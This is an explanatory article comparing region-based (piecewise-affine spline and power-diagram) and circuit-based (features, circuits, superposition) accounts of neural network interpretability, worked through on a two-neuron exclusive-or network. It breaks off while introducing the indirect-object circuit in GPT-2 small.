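# Partition-based and circuit-based accounts of neural networks

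## Regions and circuits in one small network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Its numerical settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer, so it can work well while its makers have little idea how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. It treats the choice of parts as an open problem. Many single units, the obvious candidates, respond to several unrelated things.

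Most theoretical work on how to divide a network follows one of two proposals. The partition-based account divides the space of possible inputs into regions and gives the simple rule that the network applies in each region. The circuit-based account identifies units in the network that detect properties of the input, and traces the connections through which they affect one another and the output. A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to describe completely in both ways.

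### The parts of a network

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a ReLU neuron is on when its total is above zero and off otherwise. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and a hidden layer is one between the network's input and its output.

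Without the ReLU, each layer would be an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so, as Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) note in *Mad Max*, a network with no nonlinear step would be equivalent to a single affine map however many layers it had. The ReLU prevents this while adding very little nonlinearity. Each neuron is still affine on either side of its threshold, and the region account depends on this.

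In the circuit account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve at a certain angle in a photograph. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, proposed that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, with features as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges.

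### The exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or of two binary inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No affine function f can compute it. Any such function satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1), because both sides equal the sum of the two weights plus twice the constant, but for exclusive-or the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. Applying a threshold to the output does not help, because if f(1,0) and f(0,1) both exceed the threshold, their sum exceeds twice the threshold, and so at least one of f(0,0) and f(1,1) must exceed it too. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a one-layer network from 1958, therefore could not represent the function. According to the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), this failure played an important part in ending the first wave of AI research.

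One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons is enough:

s = x1 + x2
h1 = relu(s − 0.5)
h2 = relu(s − 1.5)
y = 2·h1 − 6·h2

Nobody trained this network; its weights are simply convenient ones. On the four binary inputs it gives the right answers.

| x1 | x2 | s | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

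### The network by its regions

Now let x1 and x2 be any real numbers, so the possible inputs fill a plane. Neuron h1 switches on at the line x1 + x2 = 0.5, and h2 at the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. These parallel lines cut the plane into three pieces. Within each piece the same neurons stay on, so we can replace each relu with either zero or the expression inside it, leaving only ordinary algebra.

| Inputs | h1, h2 | Output y | Derivatives of y in x1 and x2 |
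|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0.5 | off, off | 0 | 0, 0 |
| s from 0.5 to 1.5 | on, off | 2(s − 0.5) = 2s − 1 | 2, 2 |
| s above 1.5 | on, on | 2(s − 0.5) − 6(s − 1.5) = 8 − 4s | −4, −4 |

Each row describes a region, which is a set of inputs on which the network applies one affine map. Together, the regions form the partition of the input space. The activation pattern lists which neurons are on and off, and it labels the region. The derivatives in the last column make up the Jacobian, which inside a region is the matrix of the affine map. The input (0,0) falls in the region where y = 0. At (1,0) and (0,1), s = 1, so y = 2s − 1 = 1. At (1,1), s = 2, so y = 8 − 4s = 0.

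Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, write any network with one hidden ReLU layer in this form:

y = W2 · D(x) · (W1·x + b1) + b2

Here W1 and W2 are the weight matrices of the hidden layer and the output, b1 and b2 are their biases, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. D(x) changes only when the input crosses a neuron's boundary. With two inputs, this boundary is a line. In general, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Balestriero and Baraniuk's spline formula extends the idea to deep networks.

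Two neurons could have four activation patterns, but only three occur here. The fourth, with h2 on and h1 off, would require s to be both above 1.5 and below 0.5. If the two lines crossed, all four patterns would occur. Pascanu and colleagues give the number of regions formed by m lines, no two parallel and no three meeting at a point, as m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1, which is 4 for two lines and 56 for ten.

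The table of regions gives the network's output for every input, including those nobody considered. The output rises from 0 at s = 0.5 to 2 at s = 1.5, then falls through 0 at s = 2 and keeps falling. If y above 0.5 counts as 1, the network answers 1 on a diagonal stripe from s = 0.75 to s = 1.875. The input (0.9, 0.9) lies on that stripe although both values are nearly 1, and (3, −2) gets the same output as (1, 0). *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows a trained two-neuron ReLU network that solves exclusive-or with such a stripe, and notes that the solution does not generalize beyond the range of the training data.

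The dependence between the three rules is harder to see from the table. Their slopes with respect to s are 0, 2 and −4, so the slope changes by 2 at the first boundary and by −6 at the second, and these changes are the two output weights. Changing the −6 to −5 would alter only the rule for s above 1.5, while changing the 2 would alter both nonzero rules. Pascanu and colleagues consider such dependence important. A deep network with as many regions as theirs would grossly overfit its training data if all the regions could vary separately, and they attribute the network's ability to generalise to its shared parameters. The table also doesn't explain why the output should turn downwards at s = 1.5.

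### The network by its circuit

On binary inputs, h1 is above zero when at least one input is active, and h2 is above zero only when both are. The output weights h1 by 2 and h2 by −6. With one active input, h1 is 0.5 and contributes 1, and h2 contributes nothing. With two, h1 is 1.5 and contributes 3, and h2 is 0.5 and contributes −3, so the two cancel. The network therefore computes "at least one, but not both". The output turns down at s = 1.5 because h2 becomes active there.

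In terms of features, one hidden neuron represents "at least one", another represents "both", and the direction (2, −6) in the hidden layer represents exclusive-or. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) produce the hidden activations (0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), which both lie on the line 2·h1 = 6·h2. The other two inputs both produce (0.5, 0), which lies off that line. The hidden layer thus rearranges the inputs so that an affine readout can separate the two pairs, which is impossible in the original plane.

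A circuit can also be used to predict the effects of changing a network's internals. Ablation means removing an internal activation, usually by setting it to zero. Ablating h2 should change the answer only on (1,1), and it does, giving outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 3 for the four inputs. Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Running (1,1) with the value of h2 from (1,0) also gives 3. Olah and colleagues regard this kind of check as the great advantage of circuits, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. They report finding circuits in a real vision network that implement AND, OR and XOR over high-level visual features. In the toy network, ablating h1 on (1,1) leaves h1 off and h2 on. This is the one activation pattern that no input can produce, so the table of regions has no row for it.

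The labels in the circuit description are reliable only for the four binary inputs. The input (2, 0) has only one active value, but it still turns h2 on and brings the output to 0, because the exact condition for h2 is that s is above 1.5, not that both inputs are active. The same example is a problem for interpreting directions, since (2, 0) points the same way as (1, 0) and differs only in length. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for large networks, using "polytope" to mean a region. Scaling up the activations in one layer can push later neurons across their thresholds, which may change what the later layers represent.

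### Other networks for the same task

A hand-made network for exclusive-or might not be typical of trained ones. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on the task from random starting weights, with −1 and +1 as the input values. The 296 networks that reached the target accuracy fell into six main types. In all six, the two neurons' boundaries are parallel or coincide. One type, with 34 networks, has the same layout as the network above but different thresholds. When the inputs are converted to 0 and 1, its neurons switch on at s = 0 and s = 1.

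The most common type, with 88 networks, works differently. Both of its boundaries lie at s = 1. One neuron is on above that line, the other is on below it, and the output is a constant minus both. Its circuit can be read as "not both and not neither", and its partition has two regions, while the hand-made network's has three. Both give the same answers on the four binary inputs.

A network's function does not determine its circuit, even when the function is known at every point of the plane. Replacing h1 with two identical copies, each with output weight 1, leaves y unchanged everywhere but adds a node to the circuit. Adding a third neuron, relu(x1), with output weight 0 also leaves the function and its three affine pieces unchanged, but the neuron's boundary crosses the other two lines and raises the number of activation patterns from three to six. The number of patterns can therefore differ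 from the number of distinct affine maps, although the two are equal in the original network. Theiss and colleagues proved that a broad class of such function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. They also built pairs of larger networks that compute exactly the same function, although the similarities between internal responses to different inputs are nearly uncorrelated across the two networks.

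### A short history

The region account developed alongside the ReLU. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, showed that these units worked better than binary ones for recognising objects, and remarked that N of them can divide the surface of a sphere, if its dimension is high enough, into 2^N regions with a different linear model in each. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, described the input as selecting a subset of active neurons on which all computation is linear. Researchers then began to count the regions to measure how complicated a function a network can express. Pascanu and colleagues used the count in 2013 to compare deep networks with shallow ones, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) improved the bounds in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. In 2018 Balestriero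 and Baraniuk connected the subject to splines, the functions that approximation theory builds by joining simple pieces. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still reviews their theory as mathematical groundwork. The circuit account took its model from biology. In 2020 Olah and colleagues compared their work to the first look at cells through a microscope and made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They also described superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, which the field has studied ever since. In 2022 Black and colleagues connected the two accounts by proposing regions as a better basic unit than directions for circuit research.

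### Where the accounts disagree

The choice between the descriptions is mostly a matter of preference for two neurons, since anyone can derive both from the weights and write them down. But nobody can write out either description in full for a large network, and the choice affects what researchers measure and what they expect to find.

The most basic difference between the two accounts is where they locate meaning. "Exactly one input is active" could be the meaning of the strip between the two lines or of the direction (2, −6) in the hidden layer, and in a large network researchers would search for different things depending on which they chose. The accounts also differ in the length of their descriptions. Three rules and two neurons are equally easy to list, but the number of regions can grow exponentially as neurons are added, while a list of neurons is of little use if each one has several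 unrelated meanings. Finally, the accounts offer different explanations of two puzzling facts about trained networks. Some networks begin to generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, perhaps because the regions rearrange around the data or because a circuit forms slowly. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can also flip a classifier's answer, perhaps because a boundary is close by or because features overlap and interfere.

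Partition-based and circuit-based explanations can both look right while being wrong about the network, and they go wrong in different ways. Another practical question is what each has achieved on language models, whose input spaces nobody can draw. The two accounts may also be compatible. Black and colleagues observe that an activation pattern identifies both a region and a pathway through the layers, so the same record of which units are on or off may belong to both descriptions.

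## The case for describing a network by its regions

Once training has stopped, a network's weights fix its function exactly. In the essay *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?*, Thomas Walker complains that mechanistic interpretability largely ignores this function. Researchers in the field want to know what each component does, and when they can't find a clean description, they perturb the network and infer the component's role from what changes. Walker compares this to estimating the slope of a curve from a few nearby points when the formula for the curve is already known. A network's formula may be unwieldy, but trained networks generalise remarkably well, which he takes as a hint that the function may be simpler than people expect.

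*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to study the function, because many sets of weights can produce the same one. Duplicating a neuron changed the weights of the exclusive-or network but not its function, and reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, does the same in any network. Looking at activations instead of weights is also risky, because an attacker can alter an image so that the activations change while the input stays on the same side of the decision boundary.

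Besides being exact, the region account has to put the network's function into a form that people can use. The weights are already an exact description, but nobody can read them.

### One affine map per region

The formula for one hidden layer extends directly to two. Each layer has its own diagonal on/off matrix, or mask, D1 or D2:

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

While the masks stay constant, we can multiply out the brackets and get f(x) = A_r·x + b_r for every x in region r, where

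A_r = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1
b_r = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any depth by induction, since each further layer only multiplies the existing matrix by one more mask and one more weight matrix. The weight matrices are the same in every region, so the product differs between regions only because the masks do.

Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, write the whole network as a single sum over its regions:

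f(x) = Σ_r (A_r·x + b_r)·1[x in r]

The last factor is 1 when x lies in region r and 0 otherwise, so only one term contributes for any input x. A continuous function of this form is an affine spline. In principle, one could fit such a spline to data without a network, but choosing where the pieces meet is a hard combinatorial problem even with one input variable, and it is unclear how to extend the method to two. In a network, the pieces move whenever training adjusts the weights.

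The same algebra covers most parts of an image classifier. A convolution, which applies one small filter at every position in an image, is multiplication by a weight matrix with many repeated entries. After training, batch normalisation rescales activations using stored numbers, so it is also an affine map. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, extend the exact calculation to networks that add the output of an early layer to the input of a later one. The sum of two affine maps is affine, so each region still has a single rule.

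### Why later boundaries bend

The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane perpendicular to the neuron's weights. Each region of the first layer is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex. A second-layer neuron also has a flat boundary, but in the space of first-layer activations. In the input space that boundary changes direction wherever a first-layer neuron switches. Three neurons are enough to see it:

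h1 = relu(x1)
h2 = relu(x2)
g = relu(h1 + h2 − 1)

| First-layer region | Expression inside g | Boundary of g |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 | the line x1 + x2 = 1 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | x1 − 1 | the line x1 = 1 |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | x2 − 1 | the line x2 = 1 |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | −1 | none |

The boundary of g runs from the left along x2 = 1, turns at (0,1) onto the diagonal, turns again at (1,0), and runs straight down. It cuts three of the four quadrants, which makes seven regions. Each region is still convex because the boundary is straight within each quadrant and bends only where it meets an earlier boundary.

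Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, describe these boundaries as bent hyperplanes and point out that one can cross itself or consist of separate pieces. For example, a neuron relu(y − 0.5) added after the output of the exclusive-or network would be on only in the diagonal stripe where the network's answer is 1, so its boundary would be two separate pieces, the stripe's parallel edges.

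Crossing a boundary normally switches one neuron on or off and leaves the rest unchanged. The Jacobians on the two sides then differ by the product of that neuron's effect on the output and its weights expressed in terms of the network's input. This is why the slope changes in the exclusive-or network matched its output weights. Neighbouring regions therefore have closely related rules, though distant regions may have very different ones. Gaines and Bi also prove that, for almost all settings of the weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs. This limit doesn't depend on the network's width or depth. The total number of regions can be extremely large while the surroundings of a typical region stay fairly simple.

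### Max-affine splines

The algebra so far gives the rule for each region but treats the partition as something to work out separately. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that, for a single layer, the rules already determine it. They used max-affine splines, which are functions of the form

m(x) = max over k of (a_k·x + b_k)

With two inputs, one can picture several tilted planes above the input plane, where m(x) is the height of the highest plane at x. Each region is the area where one plane is highest. Black and colleagues explain that taking the maximum automatically selects the right rule, so there is no need to find the region first. A ReLU neuron is the case with two planes, w·x + b and 0. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in a group, has one plane for each member of the group.

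A layer has one such spline for each of its outputs, and Balestriero and Baraniuk call the set a max-affine spline operator. A network is a chain of these operators. Every max-affine spline is convex, so its slope never decreases along a line. The output of the exclusive-or network has slopes 0, 2 and −4, so it is not convex. The slope falls because the output layer gives h2 a negative weight. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a chain of two or more operators can approximate an arbitrary mapping, convex or not.

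Balestriero and Baraniuk also interpret the matrix A_r. In a classifier with one output per class, each row of A_r is a template for a class, and the class's score is the inner product of the input with the template, plus an offset. Radar engineers use a similar method, the matched filter, to detect a known signal in noise, but a network's templates change from region to region. Balestriero and Baraniuk added a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes towards being orthogonal. It improved accuracy and reduced overfitting on three standard sets of small images, with no change to the architecture. This is good evidence that the templates are useful quantities to control in training, but weaker evidence that they explain a classifier's decisions, since a penalty can help for many reasons.

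### Power diagrams and centroids

The partition of a layer also has a description in terms of distances. A Voronoi diagram divides space by assigning each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram adds a number for each centre that extends or shrinks its reach, so that region k contains the points for which

‖x − μ_k‖² − ρ_k

is smallest. The vector μ_k is the centroid and ρ_k is the radius, although ρ_k behaves like a squared length and can be negative. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that every layer built from max-affine splines divides its input space in this way.

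Expanding the adjusted distance ‖x − μ_k‖² − ρ_k gives ‖x‖² − 2μ_k·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ρ_k. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every k, so it cannot affect which k gives the smallest value. If we set μ_k = a_k and ρ_k = 2b_k + ‖a_k‖², the remaining terms equal −2(a_k·x + b_k), which is smallest when a_k·x + b_k is largest. The nearest centre by this adjusted distance therefore belongs to the plane that is highest at x.

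In a whole layer each neuron picks its own highest plane, and adding up the separate maxima gives the maximum of all the possible sums. For a ReLU layer, the centroid of a region is therefore the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. Its radius is twice the sum of their biases plus ‖μ‖². The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network has these values:

| Neurons on | Centroid | Radius | Inputs in the region |
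|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | s below 0.5 |
| h1 | (1, 1) | 1 | s from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h2 | (1, 1) | −1 | none |
| h1 and h2 | (2, 2) | 4 | s above 1.5 |

The impossible pattern, with h2 on and h1 off, has the same centroid as the pattern with h1 alone but a smaller radius, so no point is assigned to it. The middle region's centroid, (1, 1), has s = 2, so it lies outside that region and inside the next one. The radius makes this possible, according to *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), and Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, consider it the likely case. A centroid therefore need not be the middle of its region or a typical point in it.

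In a deep network, each layer divides the regions of the layers before it with a new power diagram. Suppose that A is the matrix of the affine map up to some layer and B is the matrix of the next layer, both for the same region. The next layer's centroid in its own input space is the sum of the rows of B, or Bᵀ·1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Carrying it back to the network's input means multiplying by Aᵀ, and Aᵀ·Bᵀ·1 = (B·A)ᵀ·1. Since B·A is the matrix of the combined map, the same formula holds at every depth:

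μ = Jᵀ·1

The centroid is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian J. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the procedure training uses to find derivatives, and requires no knowledge of any other region. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues note that the centroid is also a sum of saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects an output. Researchers used saliency maps long before anyone connected them with power diagrams.

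The formula discards some information because two outputs cancel in the sum when one rises as fast as the other falls in the same direction. Walker and colleagues also warn that the centroids and radii of a deep network do not reconstruct its partition. For example, the exclusive-or network with its output layer included has the rules 0, 2s − 1 and 8 − 4s. The power-diagram formula would assign each input to the rule with the highest value. At (0, 0) that is the third rule, with a value of 8, although (0, 0) lies in the first region. Walker and colleagues keep the name "centroid" for simplicity, and the centroid's later use as a possible carrier of features relies more on the Jacobian than on the diagram.

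### Computing the regions of a trained network

Finding the region that contains a given input takes little compute, since it only requires running the network and noting which neurons are on. In power diagram terms, a layer of K ReLU neurons selects one of up to 2^K cells with only K comparisons. Mapping the regions around that input is much harder, and two exact tools and one estimate exist for doing so.

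SplineCam, the method of Humayun and colleagues, computes the exact partition on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. It starts with a polygon on the slice and draws the lines where first-layer boundaries cross it. The crossings and the segments between them form a graph, and SplineCam finds the regions by searching for the graph's smallest closed loops. Within each region the first layer is affine, so the boundaries of second-layer neurons are also straight lines, and SplineCam uses them to divide the region in the same way. It repeats this for every layer. On an untrained one-layer network with 1,000 neurons and about 8,000 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The regions had close to four edges each on average, whatever the architecture. This agrees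 with the limit of 2d that Gaines and Bi later proved, where d is the dimension, which is 2 for a slice.

The slices can expose errors. Humayun and colleagues sampled points from the boundary between tops and trousers in a clothing classifier, and the pictures looked like mixtures of the two, as one would hope. In a digit classifier, some points on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place. But a slice is a very small sample. Balestriero and colleagues show one for a network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies, on the plane through three training photographs. The slice shows many regions exactly, but it covers only two directions out of 4,096, and most of its points are blends of the three photographs.

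AffineLens works in the full input space. Given a bounded box of inputs, it uses linear programming, a standard method for solving problems with linear constraints, to find which neuron boundaries cross the box. It then locates the region around a starting point, steps across each of its faces into the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. It repeats this search inside every region with the next layer's neurons. Wei and colleagues prove that the search finds every region, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 64 neurons had 742 regions with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five, the most inputs for which they give complete counts. For image classifiers they went back to two-dimensional views. They concede that the growth in regions and the repeated linear programs may rule out wide or deep networks. AffineLens separates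 regions by activation pattern, so a neuron with no effect on the output would still increase the count.

Researchers who want a number for a large network usually settle for an estimate of local complexity, which is roughly how many boundaries pass near an input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, compute it as follows:

1. Choose an input x, a radius ε and a set of random perpendicular directions v1, v2 and so on, each of length 1.
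2. Form the points x + ε·v and x − ε·v for every direction. These are the corners of a small solid around x.
3. Pass the corners into the first layer and count the neurons that receive a positive total for some corners and a negative total for others. The boundary of each such neuron must cut the solid.
4. Pass the corners through to the next layer, count again, and continue layer by layer.

The count of boundaries that cut the solid is exact in the first layer. From the second layer on it is approximate, because earlier layers may have bent the solid and the method relies on its corners still describing it. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in an image classifier with convolutional layers. It stayed low for radii up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii. They used a radius of 0.005 for networks of this kind and 0.0001 for a deeper one, with 25 directions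 around each of 1,024 inputs. In later experiments, the changes in local complexity during training looked similar for large and small radii.

That is more reassuring for comparisons over time than for the absolute numbers. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and a random direction in that space is nearly perpendicular to any given neuron's weights. With 25 directions, the solid typically reaches only a few per cent of ε towards a boundary, so the estimate often misses boundaries well within ε of the image. It is more trustworthy for judging whether boundaries near the data are becoming denser or sparser, which is how researchers use it in the debate over delayed generalisation.

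### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use activation functions that curve gently instead of turning a corner at zero, and for them no region has an exactly affine rule. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend the theory by replacing the choice of a region with a probability. A ReLU neuron with total u chooses between two rules, u and 0. They model the neuron's input as a draw from one of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each rule, and calculate the probability that it came from the "on" cloud:

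p = e^u / (e^u + 1)

The probability p is the sigmoid function of u. Weighting the two rules by their probabilities gives the output p·u, which is the sigmoid gated linear unit. Researchers had already developed this activation function on other grounds, so deriving it here counts in the theory's favour. Adding a parameter that sharpens or flattens the probability produces a family of functions, with the ReLU at one extreme and a straight line at the other. Swish lies between them. Other researchers had found it by experiment, and it performed very well in computer vision.

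Unlike the hard version, the soft version retains information about how close an input is to the boundary. When u = 4, p is 0.98 and the output is 3.93, almost the same as the ReLU's 4. When u = 0.5, p is only 0.62 and the output is 0.31, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU. The region account is therefore nearly right far from a boundary, but the two rules blend near one.

The change also separates the neuron's multiplier from its slope, which are identical for a ReLU. The neuron multiplies its total by p, but the slope of its output is p + u·p·(1 − p), because p changes with u. At u = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.62 and the slope is 0.74. The matrix built from the multipliers is therefore no longer the Jacobian, and anyone extending results from ReLU networks has to decide which matrix to use.

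### Transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also departs from the theory in its attention layers, which mix information between words or parts of words. These layers calculate weights from products of activations, then multiply other activations by those weights. Even the simplest product, x1·x2, has no linear regions, because its Jacobian, (x2, x1), is different at every point. Attention would be linear if its weights stayed fixed, but they change with the input.

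The other departure is layer normalisation, which divides the activations by a measure of their spread. It computes this divisor from the current input, whereas batch normalisation uses stored numbers after training and so remains affine. Doubling all the activations leaves the output of layer normalisation practically unchanged. An affine map with that property throughout a region would be constant there.

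For any smooth network, one can still compute the Jacobian J at an input x and set b = f(x) − J·x, so that f(x) = J·x + b at that point. In a ReLU network, the same J and b are correct throughout the region containing x. In a transformer, they are correct at x and approximately correct nearby, but the formula doesn't determine how far from x the approximation holds. Walker and colleagues describe transformers as approximately piecewise affine and expect conclusions from the exact case to carry over because the Jacobian always exists, but its existence shows only that the centroid formula can be evaluated.

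Their experiment is more informative. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, and found that its centroids lined up with its inputs as its accuracy on unseen problems rose. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk measured local complexity in the fully connected layers of small transformers. Those layers use a smooth activation function, so a change of sign marks the middle of a gradual transition rather than a boundary. Both results suggest that quantities from the region account can track something useful in transformers, but they come from small models, and neither provides the missing partition.

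### What the account explains and what it lacks

For a ReLU network, the account completely explains behaviour near any input. Inside a region, the output is an offset plus one term for each input value, so each pixel's contribution relative to zero is exact. The Jacobian also gives the exact effect of any small change. In the exclusive-or network, the output at (1, 0) is 1 and the gradient there has length 2√2, so the nearest point where the output falls to 0.5 is at a distance of 0.5/(2√2) (about 0.18). This distance is exact because the point lies in the same region.

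The decision boundary of a two-class classifier is just as explicit, since it is the bent hyperplane of the output neuron. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues give a formula for the angle at which it bends between neighbouring regions, using only the direction of its flat piece in each. If the neuron g in the earlier example decided the class, the boundary would be perpendicular to (1, 0) on one side of a bend and to (1, 1) on the other, so it would turn by 45 degrees. Multiplying the output weights by ten would make the output ten times as steep without changing this angle, so measures of sensitivity alone cannot show how jagged a decision boundary is.

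Proponents of the account acknowledge several gaps. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk write that the formulas for angles and affine maps become unwieldy beyond two layers, and that their analysis does not fully cover transformers. Gaines and Bi write that calculating the partition exactly is intractable for most networks. The 2019 work on power diagrams raises a harder problem for anyone who hopes to find meaning in regions. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues checked which images shared a region and never found more than one image in any region of a standard network, throughout training. Images began to share regions only in drastically smaller networks, and only in the partition made by the early layers. In a standard network, each image thus has its own exact rule, so the rules do not group the images into kinds.

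Any general explanation must therefore come from how the rules are related, where Pascanu and colleagues also looked for the source of generalisation. Continuity and shared weights rule out most combinations of rules. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk acknowledge that the question of which remaining functions training tends to select is an important open problem.

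## The case for describing a network by its circuits

In a standard image classifier, each training image sits in its own region with its own rule, yet one curve-detecting neuron responds to many images. The circuit account starts from this reuse. Its proponents hold that training produces parts that do the same job on many inputs, and that an explanation should identify those parts and their functions and correctly predict the effects of changing them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace the idea to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Physiologists explain the heart this way, by its chambers and valves and the order in which they act.

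### The evidence from image classifiers

Olah and colleagues spent most of their essay on the first two of their three claims, that features are the units of a network and that weights connect features into circuits. They said that features and circuits can both be studied rigorously, and tried to show this on InceptionV1.

Olah and colleagues' most thorough case is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, curves appeared. The photographs that excited the neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle, as did the artificial images that excited it. When a photograph was rotated, one neuron responded less and the neuron with the next orientation responded more.

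The connections give three further reasons to think that the neuron detects curves. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The later neurons that use it respond to circles, spirals and other curved things. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights by hand to detect curves in this way, and their version behaved much like the trained one. They concede that the neuron could still have a rare second cause of firing, but so many kinds of test agree that the label "curve detector" rests on much more than a few pictures.

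A larger circuit recognises dogs' heads across four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored one to heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The separate pathways surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have used a looser test for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Their third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and one other family of low-level features in several image classifiers, and they called this evidence anecdotal. The claim matters because if every network had its own unrelated parts, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

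### Superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons like this one make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

InceptionV1 mixes some features even after it has separated them. One of its neurons detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

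Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network stores five features, A to E, in two numbers. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, and the directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product r of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but the other four readings are not zero. These unwanted values are interference. A ReLU with a threshold can remove them:

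output = relu(r − 0.4) / 0.6

| Feature | Reading, A active | Output | Reading, A and C active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| C (144°) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D (216°) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the threshold removes all the interference and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When A and C are active together, the network misses both and detects B, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only when the features that share space rarely occur together, which is the same condition Olah and colleagues gave for cars and dogs. This condition also suggests that the features can be recovered by searching for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time.

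### Finding a circuit

The search for a circuit in a language model usually begins with one narrow behaviour. The classic case is the indirect-object circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the studies that extended circuit research from images to language. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". They measured its performance by subtracting its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56.

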